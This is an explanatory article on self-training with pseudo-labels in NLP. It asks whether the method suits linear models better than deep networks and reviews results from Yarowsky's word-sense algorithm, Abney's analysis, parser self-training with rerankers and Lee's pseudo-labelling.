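# Self-training in linear models and deep neural networks: why a model's own labels help or harm, with evidence from NLP

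## What self-training is, and the claim that it suits linear models better

Self-training is a machine learning method for getting more from a small set of labelled examples. A model learns from those examples, labels a larger unlabelled set, and then learns again from both. Self-training is one of the oldest ideas in semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have used it since the 1990s to distinguish word senses, tag parts of speech and parse sentences.

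Labelled data are inputs paired with the right answers, such as book reviews that a person has marked positive or negative. Unlabelled data are the inputs alone. Unlabelled reviews usually outnumber labelled ones many times over, because reviews cost almost nothing to collect but are expensive to mark by hand.

A linear model scores an input by a weighted sum of its features. In a review, the features might be the words, with "excellent" adding to the positive score and "dull" lowering it. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine work this way. A deep network has several layers, each of which computes new features from the previous layer's output, and it learns those features along with the final weights. It can fit far more complicated patterns than a linear model on the same input, including patterns that appear in its training set only by chance.

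### The loop

A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns and that then serves as a training target. The model that assigns it is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student; in plain self-training they are one model at successive stages. A hard pseudo-label names a single class, while a soft one gives a probability for every class, such as 0.8 positive and 0.2 negative. *Semi-Supervised Sequence Modeling with Cross-View Training* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2018) used soft pseudo-labels for tagging words and hard ones for translation, where the teacher has to write out a whole sentence before a student can train on it.

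Ruder and Plank (2018), in *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift*, give the procedure in its most common form:

1. Train a model on the labelled set.
2. Apply it to every unlabelled example, which yields a probability for each class.
3. Select the examples on which the model is most confident, and add each to the labelled set with its most probable class as a hard pseudo-label.
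4. Train the model on the enlarged set and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when no remaining prediction is confident enough.

*Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), points out that if the model labelled all the unlabelled examples at once, the new classifier would perform just like the old one, so the method has to select among them. Selecting by confidence assumes that examples of the same class cluster together, that the boundary between classes runs through regions with few examples, and that the model makes most of its mistakes near that boundary. Confident predictions lie far from the boundary, so they should mostly be right.

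Clark and colleagues call the method "somewhat tautological", because the model trains on predictions it already makes. It can still learn something new, partly because some features occur together. Suppose the labelled reviews contain "excellent" but never "unputdownable". If a new review contains both words, the teacher can label it positive because of "excellent", and the student can then learn a positive weight for "unputdownable". In the next round, that word helps to label reviews that contained no useful features for the first teacher.

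Two rules are most common for step 3. One accepts every prediction whose probability exceeds a confidence threshold, often written τ. The other, called throttling, takes the n most confident predictions in each round, whatever their probabilities. Amini and colleagues describe a variant that takes a proportion of the unlabelled pool and raises that proportion each round until it reaches a half.

Choosing a threshold is hard. A low one lets in more wrong labels, but Amini and colleagues note that a very high one relies heavily on a confidence score learned from a small and possibly biased sample, and the best value may change with every round. A stricter threshold also doesn't always mean less data. In experiments with few labels, *Self-training Strategies for Sentiment Analysis* (2023) found that a strict threshold sometimes produced cleaner pseudo-labels early on, which led to a better model,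 more confident predictions and eventually a larger training set. Final performance closely tracked the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, while their number mattered little.

Both rules depend on the confidence score. Thresholding relies on good calibration, which means that the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, so nine in ten of the predictions to which it gives 0.9 should be correct. If a network gives 0.99 to almost everything, a threshold of 0.9 filters out almost nothing. Throttling only needs the model to rank its predictions reliably, and Ruder and Plank chose it for their networks for that reason. However, it takes n examples in every round, even when none should be accepted. *Neural Networks Against (and For) Self-Training* (Karisani, 2023) combined the two rules by using throttling with a minimum confidence of 0.9.

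Confidence is even less reliable under domain shift, when the labeled data differ from the data the model must handle. A classifier trained on book reviews may be confidently wrong about a review that calls a blender "quiet".

### An example with 100 labels

For example, a teacher trained on 100 labelled reviews might label a large unlabelled pool, with 3,000 of its predictions passing the threshold and 95% of those correct. The student would then train on 3,100 reviews, including 150 with wrong labels, which is more than the 100 that people labelled.

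Wrong labels can do little harm if they are scattered, so that any group of similar reviews contains about one wrong label in twenty. For example, if every review that calls a book "gripping" is in fact positive, the student trains on a group labeled 95% positive and 5% negative. The best fit is to predict "positive" with a probability of 0.95, which still gives the correct class. In logistic regression, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the gap between its label and the model's current probability. At a probability of 0.5, a wrong label pulls exactly as hard as a right one, in the opposite direction. Out of 100 "gripping" reviews, five wrong labels therefore cancel five right ones, leaving the pull of 90. The student has lost a tenth of the signal but gained thirty-one times as many reviews, so it is very likely better off overall.

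Suppose instead that the same 150 errors all involve one phrase. The pool contains 160 reviews with the phrase "not bad", all actually positive, and the teacher marks 150 of them negative because of the word "bad". Every other pseudo-label is correct, so accuracy is still 95%. At the same rate, about five of the 100 hand-labelled reviews contain the phrase. The student trains on 165 such reviews, only 15 of them labelled positive, and learns to treat "not bad" as negative. These errors are coherent, meaning that they push the model in the same direction and do not cancel when averaged. In the next round, the student becomes the teacher and marks the remaining "not bad" reviews negative with more confidence than before. This growing confidence in wrong predictions, after training on them as labels, is usually called confirmation bias.

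Weighting can change the outcome, but the result can depend on a single hand-labelled review. The training objective in Amini and colleagues averages the loss over the true labels and over the pseudo-labels separately, then adds the two averages with an adjustable weight on the pseudo-labels. When that weight is one, each of the 100 true labels counts as much as thirty pseudo-labels. The five hand-labelled "not bad" reviews then count as 150 pseudo-labels, and the ten correct pseudo-labels bring the positive total to 160, which narrowly outweighs the 150 errors. If the hand-labelled sample had contained four such reviews instead of five, the errors would have outweighed the positive total.

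The contrast between scattered and coherent errors is well supported outside self-training. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated a five-class labelling task, corrupted the labels and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the examples. When the errors were random, the network was more accurate than its score on the noisy test data suggested, because it often gave the right answer where the test label was wrong. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score was too high because the test labels had the same bias. The same problem arises when a self-trained model is tested against labels from the source it learned from.

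Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested much higher rates of random error. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images of handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each clean one. A convolutional network still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. Skewing the errors towards particular classes did little harm as long as the correct label stayed the most common one by a small margin. In the "not bad" example, that condition holds for positive reviews as a whole but fails for one group of them. The wrong labels in these experiments could depend on the true class but never on the image itself, so the robustness they demonstrate does not extend to a teacher that errs on particular kinds of input.

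For text, the nearest evidence comes from *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022), which tested BERT, a network that first learns from a large body of unlabelled text. On English news, replacing 70% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered test accuracy by only about 10%. On Hausa news, simple rules had supplied the labels (for example, a list of African countries and capitals for the class "Africa"). About half of these labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by 35%. The comparison is imperfect because the Hausa set had some 2,000 training examples and the English set 108,000. But Zhu and colleagues also found that the network fitted random errors later than correct labels, which left time to stop training before it memorised them, whereas it fitted the rule-made errors at about the same rate as correct labels. In medical imaging, *Detecting and refurbishing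 ground truth errors during training* (2026) likewise reports that systematic errors damaged a network for heart ultrasound more than random ones did.

A teacher's errors are unlikely to be random, because they come from its weights. Two reviews with the same misleading phrase, for example, will tend to get the same wrong label. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) observes, in work on speech recognition, that two different models tend to make different errors. Using a different kind of model as the student therefore offers some protection. Self-training loses most of this protection because the student is a later copy of the teacher.

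### The claim and three ways to read it

Everything so far applies to both linear models and deep networks. But a widespread view in NLP is that self-training worked well for linear models and has helped deep networks less. This view tends to appear as a passing remark in papers that go on to propose a new method, and the remarks do not all make the same point.

Rotman and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Contextualized Self-training for Low Resource Dependency Parsing*, come closest to the full claim. They write that self-training has helped with a variety of language tasks, but "its success for deep learning models has been quite limited". They add that its effect on networks is "less researched" than its effect on linear models, so the limited success may only reflect fewer attempts. Clark and colleagues write that the method is "less commonly used with neural models", which describes how often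 it is used, not how well it works, and the algorithm they propose is itself a form of self-training for networks.

Ruder and Plank write that the model cannot correct its own mistakes and that "errors are amplified", more so under domain shift. They are describing classic self-training with any model, though people sometimes cite the sentence as a finding about networks, and the mixed results that accompany it come largely from older parsers and taggers. Karisani does single out networks, writing that choosing pseudo-labels by confidence "cannot be efficiently done by neural networks" because their probabilities are poorly calibrated. This objection is about step 3 of the loop, and a better score for choosing examples might resolve it.

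However, one of the same researchers, Ruder, writes in *An overview of proxy-label approaches for semi-supervised learning* that such methods are of interest partly because deep networks have proved good at dealing with noisy labels. The other half of the claim, that linear models did well, is just as doubtful. In 2008, McClosky, Charniak and Johnson still presented a gain for a statistical parser as contrary to "the conventional wisdom" in *When is Self-Training Effective for Parsing?*.

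None of the four statements comes with the experiment that would settle the claim, which is to self-train a linear model and a deep network on the same labelled and unlabelled text. What counts as evidence also depends on what the claim means, and it can mean at least three things.

The claim that self-training suits linear models better may simply mean that it raised their scores by more than it raised those of networks. This is the easiest reading to check, but the comparison depends on how the gain is measured. If a linear model's accuracy goes from 70% to 76% and a network's from 90% to 92%, the linear model gains three times as many percentage points, but both make a fifth fewer errors.

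The claim may instead mean that a network reinforces its own mistakes more than a linear model does. The argument for this is that a network can fit any wrong label, and that poor calibration lets more wrong labels into training. The argument against it is that in the digit experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, a perceptron with no hidden layer, and therefore a linear model, fell to about 40% accuracy under label noise that the convolutional network withstood. Those errors were random, though, while the claim concerns errors that a model makes itself. Testing it requires following the wrong pseudo-labels from round to round and measuring how many the student repeats and with what confidence. Final scores are not enough, since a network could reinforce more errors and still gain more overall. The question still matters for current systems, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) names wrong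 pseudo-labels as the main driver of collapse in a form of reinforcement learning.

Self-training may also add little to neural networks because pretraining already makes better use of the same unlabelled text, not because of anything about the networks themselves. In pretraining, a network learns general features of language from raw text before it sees any task labels. Clark and colleagues describe this as a widely successful strategy for neural NLP. A pretrained network may already have learned that "unputdownable" tends to appear near "excellent", so it has less to learn from a pseudo-label. If this explanation is right, self-training should help more when networks are not pretrained. If networks instead reinforce their errors more than linear models do, removing pretraining should not make self-training more useful. It might well make it more harmful, because a weaker first teacher produces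 more errors to reinforce.

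## 1995 to 2012: mixed results with decision lists, taggers and statistical parsers

The belief that self-training worked well for linear models comes from experiments done before neural networks became standard in NLP. The most famous of these succeeded, but several others from the same years failed or gained almost nothing, and most of the successful systems had some help that plain self-training lacks.

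### Yarowsky's word-sense algorithm

"Plant" can mean a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, tried to tell such senses apart without hand-labelled sentences. He relied on collocations, the words around an ambiguous word, which usually show which sense is meant.

He started with 7,538 occurrences of "plant" and two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing". The algorithm marked each occurrence near "life" as a living thing and each one near "manufacturing" as a factory. That gave 82 examples of the first sense and 106 of the second, and left the other 7,350 (98%) unlabelled. It then ran this loop:

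1. For every collocation among the labelled examples, measure how strongly it favours one sense with the log-likelihood ratio, log(Pr(sense A | collocation) / Pr(sense B | collocation)).
2. Rank the collocations by the size of this ratio. The ranking is the decision list.
3. Label every occurrence by the highest-ranked collocation in its context, and ignore all the others.
4. Keep the labels whose probability exceeds a threshold, and return the remaining examples to the unlabelled pool.
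5. Repeat until the labels stop changing.

If "species" appears near 40 labelled examples of the living sense and none of the factory sense, the raw ratio is infinite, so the counts need smoothing. Adding 0.1 to each count gives a ratio of 40.1/0.1, or 401, whose natural logarithm is about 6. A collocation that splits evenly between the senses has a log ratio of zero and goes to the bottom of the list.

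The initial list for "plant" had the phrase "plant life" at the top, as expected from the seeds. By the end, the algorithm had found better evidence than the seed words, which had dropped out of the top ranks. "Plant growth" now ranked first, followed closely by "car" and "union", which both indicate the factory sense.

Step 4 matters because it lets Yarowsky's algorithm remove an example from the training set when its probability falls below the threshold, whereas the procedure that Ruder and Plank describe keeps every example it adds. The algorithm can therefore drop a label based on a misleading word once other examples weaken the evidence from that word. Yarowsky conceded that some strong collocations could still "become entrenched" as evidence for the wrong sense, a problem now called confirmation bias. To dislodge them, he periodically widened the context window and randomly varied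 the threshold.

Yarowsky also used the fact that writers rarely use a word in two senses in one document. In 37,232 hand-tagged examples, a word that occurred more than once in a document took its majority sense there 99.8% of the time. So if four of the five occurrences of "plant" in an article clearly mean living things, the algorithm can relabel the fifth, even if the neighbouring words suggest a factory. Strong local evidence can still override this rule. When Yarowsky applied the rule after every round, he returned all of a document's examples to the pool if their labels disagreed too much.

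This "one sense per discourse" rule helps correct the kind of error that self-training tends to reinforce. If one misleading collocation causes a wrong label, other occurrences of the word in the same document usually have different neighbours, so their majority label can override the wrong one. The rule could not help with about half the examples, because they came from documents in which the word occurred only once.

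Yarowsky tested twelve words, each with two senses and about 3,900 occurrences on average, in a 460-million-word corpus of news, scientific abstracts, speech transcripts and novels. Always guessing the more common sense would have been right 63.9% of the time. With seeds from dictionary definitions, the algorithm reached 94.8% accuracy without the discourse rule and 96.5% with it. The same kind of decision list trained on hand labels reached 96.1%.

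The claim that self-training rivals supervised training is fair, but the claim that it does better depends on the discourse rule, which the supervised version did not use. Without the rule, the best result was 95.5%, and it required a person to spend a couple of minutes per word sorting a list of suggested seeds. Each word also had only two senses, and they were very different (a fish or a musical instrument, for "bass").

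Self-training could still fail if it started from poor seeds. With only one seed word per sense, accuracy on "sake" (benefit or drink) was 59.6%, below the 82.8% from always guessing the majority sense. Dictionary seeds raised it to 95.8%. Yarowsky gives no accuracy for the first decision list, trained on the seeds alone, so readers cannot tell from his figures how much the later rounds contributed.

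### What Abney proved about it

Yarowsky offered no theory of why the loop should help. Abney (2004), in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, found quantities that several modified versions of the algorithm reduce in every round, but he could not find one for the original.

For an example x, let φₓ(j) be the current labelling: 1 for the assigned label and 0 for the others, or an even split if the example has no label yet. Let πₓ(j) be the probability that the model gives to label j. Abney's main quantity is the cross-entropy between the two, summed over all examples:

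H = −Σₓ Σⱼ φₓ(j) log πₓ(j)

An unlabelled example with two possible senses, to which the model gives 0.5 each, contributes 0.69 to H. If training then moves the model to 0.9 for one sense, the contribution rises to 1.20, because the labelling is still split evenly while the model now favours one sense. The labelling step then assigns the favoured sense, and the contribution drops to 0.11. Abney proved that the labelling step always more than offsets such rises, provided that the training step improves the fit to the current labels whenever it can. H therefore falls in each round until the algorithm reaches a critical point, where the slope of H is zero.

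However, the contribution drops to 0.11 whether or not the label is correct. H measures how well the model's predictions match labels that it mostly assigned itself. The classifier in the earlier example, which confidently marked every "not bad" review as negative, could have a very low H. The theorem explains why the loop settles, but not why it would settle on the right answer. Theories that bound the accuracy of a self-trained linear model came much later.

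In Abney's version, a labelled example may change its label but may never return to the unlabelled pool, and the threshold falls to chance level, which is 0.5 for two senses. These changes remove one of the two protections that Yarowsky relied on. Abney's analysis leaves out the other, the discourse rule.

Abney also changed how the evidence combines. Yarowsky's classifier used only the strongest collocation, whereas the provable versions average the votes of all m features of an example:

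πₓ(j) = (1/m) Σ_f θ_f(j)

Here θ_f(j) is the probability of label j given feature f. This lets several weak clues outweigh a strong one, which Yarowsky had deliberately avoided. For the versions whose training step is most like the original, Abney could prove only that they reduce a second quantity, K, where K/m is an upper bound on H. K reaches zero only if every feature of every example gives that example's label probability 1. Reducing K therefore brings the features' predictions into agreement, even if the label they predict is wrong. *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning with the Yarowsky Algorithm* (2007) extended these results to a broader family of cross-entropies.

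### Weak results on parsing and tagging

Parsing is harder than choosing between two senses, because a model has to build a tree of nested phrases for each sentence. The standard test was the Penn Treebank, whose Wall Street Journal portion has about 40,000 sentences with hand-annotated trees. Researchers score a parser by precision (the share of its phrases that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct phrases it finds), or by the F-score, which combines the two.

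Charniak (1997), in *Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics*, trained a parser on about a million words of the treebank and then ran it on 30 million more words of the same newspaper. He treated its most probable parse of each sentence as correct and added the resulting counts to the original ones. He used no confidence threshold and made only one pass. The average of precision and recall rose from 86.95% to 87.45%, but about 0.1 points of that gain came from a separate change to how the parser handled prepositional phrases.

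That is a small gain for thirty times as much text, but Charniak's conclusion lists it among the main reasons his parser beat its predecessors. Later papers tended to cite the experiment as evidence that self-training does not work for parsing, which is too harsh a reading of the results.

Steedman, Osborne and colleagues (2003), in *Bootstrapping Statistical Parsers from Small Datasets*, tried the opposite conditions, with few labels and many small rounds. They trained two different parsers on 500 hand-parsed sentences each. In every round, each parser analysed 30 new sentences and added the 20 parses it rated most probable to its own training set. On the final test, the Collins parser's score fell from 74.4% to 74.3%. On development data, it had improved slightly, while the other parser had got worse.

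The same researchers then had each parser learn from the other's output, a method called co-training. This time the Collins parser's score rose from 74.4% to 76.9%. The sentences and the selection rule were the same as before, so the unlabelled text must have contained something the parser could learn, but not from its own parses. The selection rule may have made self-training worse because it tended to favour short sentences, since the probability of a parse shrinks as the sentence gets longer.

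Results were much the same in part-of-speech tagging, where a model marks each word as a noun, verb and so on. *Bootstrapping POS taggers using Unlabelled Data* (Clark, Curran and Osborne, 2003) compared TnT, a Markov tagger, with C&C, a maximum entropy tagger. A Markov tagger multiplies the probability of each word given its tag by the probability of each tag given the two tags before it. A maximum entropy tagger is logistic regression with more than two classes, so it is a linear model in the strict sense.

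With 50 labelled sentences, self-training raised the TnT tagger's accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2% and left the C&C tagger's at about 73%. With 500, it lowered TnT's accuracy and again had no effect on C&C. With most of the treebank as labelled data, C&C's accuracy on the test set rose from 96.78% to 96.87%, which the researchers attributed to chance, and TnT's fell from 96.46% to 96.42%.

In the two smaller experiments, the taggers were retrained on everything they had labelled, because TnT gives no score for selecting sentences. Amini and colleagues point out that a model retrained on all its own labels tends to stay the same, which may explain why C&C's performance barely changed.

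Swapping labels between the taggers had a far larger effect. Starting from 50 sentences, TnT rose to 84.9% and C&C to 84.3%. When Clark, Curran and Osborne paired TnT at 91.0% with a much weaker C&C at 73.2%, both ended at 91.3%. The taggers seem to have needed labels whose errors were not their own.

### A reranker that chooses the parses

McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*, obtained self-training's first large gain on the standard parsing test. They describe the work as a control experiment for more complicated methods they had planned to try next.

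Their system had two stages. First, a generative parser produced the 50 most probable parses of each sentence. Such a parser assigns a joint probability to a sentence and its tree by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that build them. Then a reranker, a maximum entropy model with more than 1.3 million features, chose the best of the 50. Its features could describe large parts of the tree at once, such as the words on either side of a phrase's edge. Features like these are hard to fit into a generative model. Both stages learned from the hand-parsed Wall Street Journal sentences.

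The researchers ran the system on unlabelled articles from the *Los Angeles Times*. They then retrained the first stage on the hand-parsed sentences plus the new parses, in two versions. One version used the first-stage parser's top-ranked parse of each sentence, and the other used the reranker's choice. The F-scores below are for the first-stage parser alone, on a development section of the treebank.

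| Sentences added | Parser's choices | Reranker's choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| 50,000 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| 250,000 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| 500,000 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| 750,000 | 89.9 | 91.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| 1,500,000 | 90.0 | 90.8 |

This comparison is as well controlled as any from the period, because the two columns use the same learner and text and differ only in how parses were selected from the parser's own candidates. The parser got slightly worse when trained on its own first choices and improved when trained on the reranker's choices. More than half of the improvement came from the first 50,000 sentences.

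The final system used 1.75 million self-parsed sentences and counted each hand-parsed sentence five times, so hand-parsed data made up about a tenth of the total. It scored 92.1% on the standard test section, 1.1 points above the previous best. Better reranking features accounted for 0.3 points of that gain and self-training for the other 0.8.

This is arguably not self-training, because the labels came from the parser combined with a stronger model, the reranker, and only the parser was retrained on them. The parser may merely have absorbed information the reranker already captured. McClosky and colleagues reasoned that if this were the whole explanation, adding the reranker back to the retrained parser would bring no further gain. The complete system nevertheless improved from 91.3% to 92.1%. The gains did partly overlap, because the parser alone improved by 1.3 points, from 89.7% to 91.0%,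 and the benefit of adding the reranker shrank from 1.6 points to 1.1.

The researchers were less sure why the method worked. Retraining made the parser more confident, raising the odds between its first and fiftieth parses from roughly 4,000 to 1 to nearly 18,000 to 1. Confirmation bias would also increase confidence, but here accuracy rose too. The parser's candidates improved as well, with the best of its top ten parses scoring 94.8% on average, up from 94.0%. Training the parser on its own top-ranked parses instead did not change the quality of its candidates.

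McClosky and colleagues compared the original and self-trained parsers on 5,039 sentences and found no sign that unknown words had anything to do with the gains, although the self-trained parser was trained on a million extra sentences, which should have covered more of the test vocabulary. The self-trained parser was also no better at attaching prepositional phrases. The two parsers gave equivalent parses for two thirds of the sentences. Among the others, the self-trained parser tended to do better on sentences of 20 to 40 words and on those with several conjunctions, although these patterns were statistically weak. Gains and losses were also nearly equal in number. For example, of the sentences about 30 words long, some 25 improved and 22 got worse.

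The researchers thought the parser might have learned what verb phrases and clauses generally look like, which would help it find where the parts of a conjunction end. They admitted they had no idea why the reranker mattered so much. Their 2008 paper on when self-training helps linked the gains to known words in new combinations, and again not to new words. In the example of "unputdownable" and "excellent", self-training teaches a model a word it has never seen, but these parsers seem to have benefited more from learning how familiar words combine.

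### From newspapers to fiction

A parser trained on newspaper text does much worse on other writing. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*, tested their system on the Brown corpus, whose hand-parsed sections are mostly fiction. The parser trained on the Wall Street Journal scored 82.9% on Brown, against 89.7% on Journal text. Adding a reranker raised the Brown score to 85.2%, and self-training on 2.5 million sentences from the *Los Angeles Times* raised it to 87.8%. A system trained entirely on hand-parsed Brown sentences reached 88.4%.

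The abstract reports a 28% cut in errors, but that figure is measured from 82.9% and so includes the reranker's contribution. Self-training alone removed just over a sixth of the remaining errors. That is still a strong result for a system built without any Brown text, labelled or unlabelled. Without the reranker at test time, the self-trained parser scored 87.1%, slightly better than the same parser trained on Brown labels (86.7%).

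Surprisingly, more news text made the parser better at fiction. McClosky and colleagues suggest that the extra parses filled gaps in the parser's statistics, which would help with any kind of English. This would also explain why the parser improved on transcripts of telephone conversations, though by less, from 75.9% to 77.0%.

When the researchers added their system's own parses of the Brown training sentences to the training data, the parser alone improved from 84.8% to 85.6%, but the parser with its reranker fell from 86.6% to 86.1%. They could not say why. With hand-parsed Brown sentences in the training set, adding more than 250,000 self-parsed news sentences lowered the scores again, because the new counts began to outweigh the accurate ones.

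Text from the target domain did help in *Adapting WSJ-trained parsers to the British National Corpus using in-domain self-training* (2007), which used the same parser and reranker. Adding a million self-parsed trees from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, raised scores by 1.7 points on that corpus and 0.4 on the Wall Street Journal. One difference is scale, since the Brown training set has only about 20,000 sentences.

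### Few labels and no reranker

Self-training can improve a parser even without a reranker, as Reichart and Rappoport (2007) showed in *Self-training for enhancement and domain adaptation of statistical parsers*. They started with a generative parser trained on small sets of hand-parsed sentences and reported significant gains both on text like the training data and on text from a different domain. On text like the training data, self-training halved the amount of hand annotation needed.

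Steedman and colleagues also started from few labels but gained nothing. Two differences in method could each explain the conflicting results. Reichart and Rappoport parsed all their unlabelled sentences in a single pass, while Steedman and colleagues added 20 at a time and kept only the most probable parses. Many small rounds give early mistakes more chances to spread, and a preference for probable parses leaves out the difficult sentences from which a parser could learn most. None of these studies varied the two differences separately.

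A parser trained on a small labelled set has large gaps, and Steedman and colleagues thought that co-training, too, helped mainly by filling them. When they doubled the labelled data to 1,000 sentences, the gain from co-training fell from 2.5 points to 0.4. Similarly, self-training improved TnT with 50 labelled sentences but made it worse with 500. The benefit therefore shrinks as labelled data grows, at least until something like a reranker improves the pseudo-labels.

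Disappointing results continued after the parsing successes, including some that Plank reported in 2011 in work on adapting parsers to new domains. A few years later, Van Asch and Daelemans found that self-training did not always help sentiment classification and that it was hard to predict when it would, although similarity between the labelled and unlabelled texts was a useful guide.

### How linear were these models?

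Two of the models, the C&C tagger and the reranker, were strictly linear, and self-training had no measurable effect on either. When McClosky and colleagues retrained the reranker on the self-parsed sentences, they found no significant improvement, so they left it unchanged. In the most successful parsing system of the period, the linear reranker helped to produce the pseudo-labels, but a different kind of model learned from them.

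The other models are linear only in a looser sense. A generative parser multiplies the probabilities of many small steps, so the logarithm of its score is a sum with one term per step. TnT works the same way. But these models estimate their probabilities from counts, smoothed by mixing detailed statistics with cruder ones, and training does not adjust the weights to separate right answers from wrong ones.

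A weighted sum can imitate a decision list, even though the list consults a single collocation and ignores the rest. The lowest rule gets a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, then 4, then 8, with the sign showing which sense the rule favours. Each rule then outweighs all those below it combined, so the highest-ranked rule that matches always decides. Yarowsky's classifier could therefore draw only the boundaries that a linear model can draw, although it learned them differently.

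Counting all of these systems as linear, in the looser sense, does not save the common view, because the failures then count as linear too. The same parser gained 0.7 points when trained on the reranker's choices and lost 0.3 when trained on its own. It was equally linear in both runs, so linearity cannot explain the difference.

An extra source of information can improve pseudo-labels. The reranker used more than a million features that the parser could not, the discourse rule used the rest of the document, and co-training added a second model with different weaknesses. The evidence is strongest for the reranker, because its effect was tested by direct comparison. It is weaker for the discourse rule, since Yarowsky's algorithm reached 94.8% without it. Self-training helped Reichart and Rappoport's parser without any such source, so one is not always necessary when labels are few.

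The simplicity of these models may have limited the damage, because a model built on smoothed counts cannot memorise individual mistakes the way a deep network can. When McClosky and colleagues trained their parser on 1.5 million of its own parses, nearly forty times as many as it had from human annotators, it lost only 0.3 points, although they wrote that one would expect a retrained model to amplify the original's errors. But that parser labelled the new text only once, so it never trained on labels from a student that had already learned its errors. TnT and the Collins parser went through many rounds without collapsing, but the researchers measured only overall accuracy and did not track the wrong labels from one round to the next.

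## 2013 to 2018: first tests on neural networks

Between 2013 and 2018, researchers tested whether neural networks could learn from pseudo-labels, as older systems sometimes had. Pseudo-labels improved image classifiers, even compared with strong baselines. Results in language were mixed, and the most successful systems either took their labels from other models or gave the student less of the input than the teacher.

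### Lee's pseudo-labels

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from labelled and unlabelled images at the same time. Each update of the weights used 32 labelled images and 256 unlabelled ones. For every unlabelled image, Lee took the class to which the network currently gave the highest probability and treated it as the true class, with no confidence threshold. The loss was

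L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y, f) + α(t) · (1/n′) Σ ℓ(y′, f′)

The first sum runs over the n labelled images in the batch and compares the network's output f with the true label y. The second does the same for the n′ unlabelled images and their pseudo-labels y′. Both use the cross-entropy ℓ. The weight α(t) depends on the epoch t, where one epoch is one pass through the training data. It is zero for the first 100 epochs, so that the network learns from true labels alone until its predictions are accurate enough to be useful. It then rises linearly to 3 at epoch 600 and stays there. Lee warned that too high a weight disturbs training even on the labelled images, while too low a weight loses the benefit of the unlabelled ones.

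Lee's method also recomputes the pseudo-labels at every update, so a wrong label is replaced as soon as the network's prediction changes. By contrast, the usual self-training loop keeps every label it has added.

These are the error rates on the test digits, in per cent:

| Labelled images | 100 | 600 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 21.89 | 8.57 | 6.59 | 3.72 |
| With pseudo-labels | 16.15 | 5.03 | 4.30 | 2.80 |
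| With pseudo-labels and pretraining | 10.49 | 4.01 | 3.46 | 2.69 |

Pseudo-labels removed about a quarter of the errors with 100 labels and two fifths with 600. The figures are averages over 30 random splits for 100 labels and ten for the others, so the gains are unlikely to be luck. However, Lee chose some of the settings using another 1,000 labelled images, ten times as many as the smallest training set. The pretrained network first learned to restore images with half their pixels blanked out. Lee gives no result for pretraining without pseudo-labels, so the last row doesn't show how much pseudo-labels added to pretraining.

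Lee's network had a single hidden layer of 5,000 units, although the paper's subtitle mentions deep neural networks. Lee also quoted earlier results for support vector machines. With 100 labels, an ordinary support vector machine had an error rate of 23.44%, and a transductive one, which also learns from the unlabelled images, had an error rate of 16.81%. This is a 28% reduction in errors, compared with 26% for Lee's network. With more labels, the network gained proportionally more than the support vector machine. The comparison is loose because the earlier experiments split the data differently and Lee does not say whether the support vector machines were linear, but it gives no sign that the network was at a disadvantage.

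Lee attributed the gain to lower entropy in the network's predictions. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is high when probability is spread over several classes and zero when one class has all of it. Training on the most probable class lowers the entropy. With 600 labels, pseudo-labels reduced it from 0.0349 to 0.0067 on the unlabelled images and from 0.0317 to 0.0114 on the test images. If the classes form separate clusters, a model can lower the entropy by placing its boundary in the gaps between them.

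But a flexible network can become certain without finding the gaps between classes. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which a small network with three hidden layers was trained, with a penalty on entropy, on points that formed two interlocking crescents. After 1,000 steps the network was extremely confident at every point, yet its boundary cut through the crescents and bent around individual points. A linear model can also raise its confidence by scaling up all its weights, but it cannot bend its boundary around a single point. Networks might do worse than linear models for this reason, although the evidence comes from a toy problem, and Lee's network improved at classifying digits when trained on a closely related objective.

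### Parsers that learned from other parsers

In parsing, two leading neural systems of the time learned from large amounts of pseudo-labelled text, but the labels came from other parsers. In *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014) built a network that reads a sentence and writes out its tree as a string of brackets. When they trained their first version on 40,000 hand-parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, its F-score was below 70. They then used BerkeleyParser, an established statistical parser, to parse about seven million news sentences, and added these to about 90,000 hand-parsed ones. Trained on the combined data, the network scored 90.5, about the same as BerkeleyParser's 90.4.

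A second version had an attention mechanism, which lets the network look back at particular words of the sentence while it writes the tree. Trained only on the hand-parsed *Journal* sentences, it scored 88.3. To build a larger training set, Vinyals and colleagues ran a second parser, ZPar, and kept only sentences for which both parsers produced exactly the same tree. Trained on about 11 million of these, the network scored 92.5, two points above either parser and higher than any earlier result they listed. The agreement filter doesn't account for all of the rise from 90.5 to 92.5, because the network had also improved.

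The same experiments give an early comparison with pretraining. Vinyals and colleagues started their network from word vectors, lists of numbers that a separate program had learned from raw text to represent each word. These vectors added only 0.3 to 0.4 points to the development score, while the agreed sentences and the extra hand-parsed ones together added 4.6. Word vectors are a weak form of pretraining by later standards, but at this stage pseudo-labels were a better use of unlabelled text.

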